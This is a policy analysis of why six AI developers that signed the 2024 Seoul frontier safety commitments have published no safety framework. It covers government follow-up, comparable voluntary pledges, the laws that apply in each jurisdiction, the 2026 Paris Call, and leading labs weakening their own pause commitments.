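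None of the companies seems to have made the "no frontier AI" argument in public. IBM presented its statement as a response to the Seoul commitments, and Samsung says it fulfilled its pledge, although it names the wrong pledge. The argument is strongest for 01.AI, which had ruled out larger models before it joined. It is plausible for IBM, Samsung and TII, but hard to accept for MiniMax, which compares its own model with the best closed ones. Even where the argument is plausible, it is a better excuse for a short framework than for none. It does make the breach less serious, because the lack of a framework is much less dangerous for a compact Falcon model than for GLM-5.3.

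### Companies from the same country

Nationality does not explain who published either, since G42 and TII are both in Abu Dhabi and only G42 published a framework. *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* (Cabral, 2025) reported on it on 6 February, four days before the deadline. G42 works with leading foreign technology companies and may have wanted to reassure them, whereas TII, a government research body, may have felt less pressure. This is a guess, since neither has explained the difference.

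Naver and Samsung, both South Korean, signed both of the Seoul pledges and published documents with almost the same title. Naver, an internet company that builds its own large language models, wrote about loss of control and biochemical weapons, while Samsung, which mainly sells devices and components, wrote about toxicity and bias. Their kind of business seems to explain this difference better than their country does. Among the eleven American signatories, only IBM and Inflection lack a framework that METR counts.

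China is the exception because none of its three signatories has published a safety framework. Zhipu and MiniMax still build some of the strongest open-weight models, while 01.AI no longer tries to, so their business plans cannot explain why all three lack one. The Chinese market or its regulation may discourage publication, which would fit with how rarely Chinese developers release any safety results. But three companies are too few to confirm this, especially without a Chinese signatory that did publish to compare them with.

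## What could make a signatory publish

The pledge has no enforcement terms, so any pressure on the companies that haven't published a framework has to come from outside it. The two governments that announced the pledge were the obvious candidates to apply that pressure.

### The governments behind the pledge

British ministers have said they expect companies to keep their word, but there is little sign that the government has checked whether they do. In July 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing to make the signatories honour the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, answered that the government expected them all "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She gave almost the same reply when asked whether Google had complied in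 the case of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not assess whether the company had complied.

AISI's private discussions may have done some good, but Clark described them as covering how companies implement their frameworks, which a company without a framework cannot do.

Neither Britain nor South Korea appears to have reported on compliance, publicly questioned any of the six companies or removed one from the list. The British government's page records only additions. Britain may have had a reason to avoid criticizing companies publicly, since AISI relies on their goodwill for early access to their models. That reason is weak for Inflection and TII, whose models AISI has much less need to see.

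Some UK members of parliament are pressing the government about AI legislation. After the breach at Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models, a parliamentary committee wrote to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering new legal requirements. In May 2026 an MP asked ministers where their AI bill was. The reply, as given in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, was about the government's plan for economic growth from AI.

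The later summits did not follow up either. At Paris in February 2025, where the frameworks were due, about 60 countries signed a statement that noted the earlier voluntary commitments but did not address whether companies had kept them. Britain did not sign. Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, wrote that the agreement did almost nothing to make AI safer. At the India summit in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but nobody appears to have reviewed the old ones.

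The French AI safety group CeSIA argues in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") that companies will abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. The group wants something closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards and inspects nuclear sites.

### Public lists

Public tracking continued from March to December 2025, but no other company joined the twelve that had already published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025).

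By then, though, only the most reluctant companies were left. Publicity may have worked better around the deadline, since six of the original signatories published in February 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which released only a draft. But they also faced a fixed date and a summit attended by many journalists, so it is impossible to say how much the trackers contributed.

Companies also seem to lose very little by not publishing. Zhipu's market value rose about ninefold in the months after it went public, although it had not published a framework. A lack of expertise is not much of an excuse either, because METR publishes example drafts and offers to help developers write their own. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Zhipu and Mistral each publish a full framework. Neither appears to have done so.

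### What happened with the White House commitments

The closest comparison is with the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, which covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each item independently, agreed on 76% of the items and settled the rest with their co-authors.

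The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The study included two of the six companies without a safety framework, IBM (53%) and Inflection (37%). Both were among the eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights.

Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%.

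It is hard to tell whether signing early or joining the Forum makes a company behave better, because six of the seven early signers are the six Forum members. The seventh is Inflection, whose 37% is below the average of the companies that signed later, so signing early did not do much for what Inflection published.

The Forum's members are also among the richest developers, with the most advanced models and large safety teams, and they might have published as much without signing anything. To separate the effect of a pledge from the kind of company that makes one, researchers would need data on what the companies did before they signed, or a comparison with similar companies that never signed. The study has neither. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' existing business practices fit the commitments better. Forum membership also helps a company earn one of the 30 points, for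 sharing information about risks, but one point explains little of a gap of 33 percentage points.

The scores also measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company that protected its model weights well without disclosing it would get zero, while companies that made no audio or images could get full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count and require companies to publish it. The Seoul commitments did better on this than the White House ones because they named a document and a date. This made the breach easy to see, but didn't force any company to fix it.

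### What the laws require

Several governments have since passed laws that partly overlap with the commitments. Most apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | Main threshold | In force | What the developer must produce | Public? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | More than 10^25 operations | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation; under the Code, a safety framework | A summary at most | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
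| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | Safety framework | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | January 2027 | Safety framework | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations | January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | Risk assessment and a system for handling incidents, reported to the science ministry | No | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
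| Chinese rules on generative AI | A service offered to the public in mainland China | August 2023 | Registration and a security assessment | No | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

The two American laws come closest to the Seoul commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Unlike a voluntary pledge, this means a developer can violate the law by breaking its own published rules. It also gives companies a reason to write vague rules. Smaller developers above the compute threshold need only publish a report on each new frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

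New York's law was originally much tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how an amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the New York and California laws in one respect, by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

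There is some evidence that laws of this kind lead the companies they cover to improve their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework that covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which is in its voluntary policy. But all five companies had already published something, so this is not evidence that a law can make a company without a framework publish one.

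The Chinese rules are the furthest from the Seoul commitments. Companies must register their algorithms, assess security before they launch a service and remove unlawful content, but no binding national rule explicitly addresses the severe risks of frontier AI. Zhipu did sign a set of Chinese safety commitments in 2024, drawn up by a research institute under the industry ministry. These commit companies to assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to putting someone in charge of safety. One of the Institute's reviewers dismissed them as "generic".

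The Institute also points out that Chinese companies may take draft laws and official standards at least as seriously as American companies take their own voluntary commitments. If so, a Chinese standard that called for a public framework would probably affect Zhipu more than another foreign pledge would.

### Which of the six companies the laws reach

The next table shows how each law's closest equivalent to the framework duty applies to the six companies. Several entries are uncertain because the companies do not disclose how much compute they use.

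| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) | AI Basic Act | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Zhipu | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| IBM | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Samsung | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Inflection | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |
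| TII | Probably not | No | No | Probably not | No |

Zhipu is exempt from California's framework duty this year because its 2025 revenue, $105 million, was far below the $500 million threshold. New York's test will use 2026 revenue, which could be much higher. IBM and Samsung easily exceed the revenue threshold, so whether they are covered depends on compute. IBM's Granite models are probably too small, and Samsung's compute is unknown. The entries for China rest on the assumption that Mistral, Inflection and TII offer no service to the public there.

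TII used roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train Falcon 180B, its large model from 2023. That is less than half the European threshold and about a twenty-sixth of the American one. The estimate assumes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12). TII's more recent models are much smaller.

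No law in the table clearly requires any of the six companies to publish a safety framework. The two American laws require publication, but it is uncertain whether they apply to any of the six. The laws that apply to Zhipu and probably to Mistral let those companies report to officials instead.

Mistral could sign the European Code of Practice and still have no public framework because the Code doesn't always require publication. Under its safety chapter, a company whose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral may well have sent the AI Office a thorough document. If so, it would be keeping its commitment under the Code while breaking the one it made in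 Seoul, and outsiders would be no better able to judge its safety practices.

A broken public promise could also count as deception under consumer protection law if customers relied on it, or under securities law if investors did, but this idea is untested. A court would probably want proof that the promise was specific and that it mattered to the people who relied on it, which may be hard to provide for such a loosely worded pledge.

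### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Mistral signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that President Macron of France hosted. Mistral is the only one of the six that signed it. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork for the pledge. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom but not South Korea, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, though an early news report counted six countries and ten companies.

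The Paris Call says more about checking compliance than the Seoul commitments. Its signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They accept oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties, and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

The more specific promises for developers are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. They will build ways to shut down a model's operations, but only those "within their control", which excludes every copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded. The text sets no deadline, names no body to check on the companies and has no penalties. It includes no commitment to publish a safety framework,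 and no mention that one signatory has still not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's view that the declaration has no effective means of enforcement. It also notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The criticism seems fair. If national authorities write strict standards, the promise to comply with them could become important, but most of the effect would come from the standards.

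### Companies that published and then retreated

A company that publishes a framework can still weaken it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published on time, as the Seoul commitments asked, but the Future of Life Institute found in its 2026 index that all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Their main reason is competition. Anthropic has argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Its policy now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with its competitors', but its board and an outside trust must approve the decision if that comparison plays a major role.

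OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards to account for risks that other developers' models already pose. It may do so only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards stay stronger than its competitors'. The Institute reports that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta has backslid on its own commitments. One reviewer saw all the developers reasoning that they need not apply their rules strictly when competitors don't follow similar ones.

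In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but neither promised to go first. Their condition was that several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify.

Under these policies, how careful the leading companies are depends partly on how careful they think their rivals are, and neither Zhipu nor Mistral has published any limits for them to check. The argument about competition is serious, because a company that pauses alone falls behind rivals that may misuse their lead. But a company with a weaker framework may still hold back, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in September 2026.
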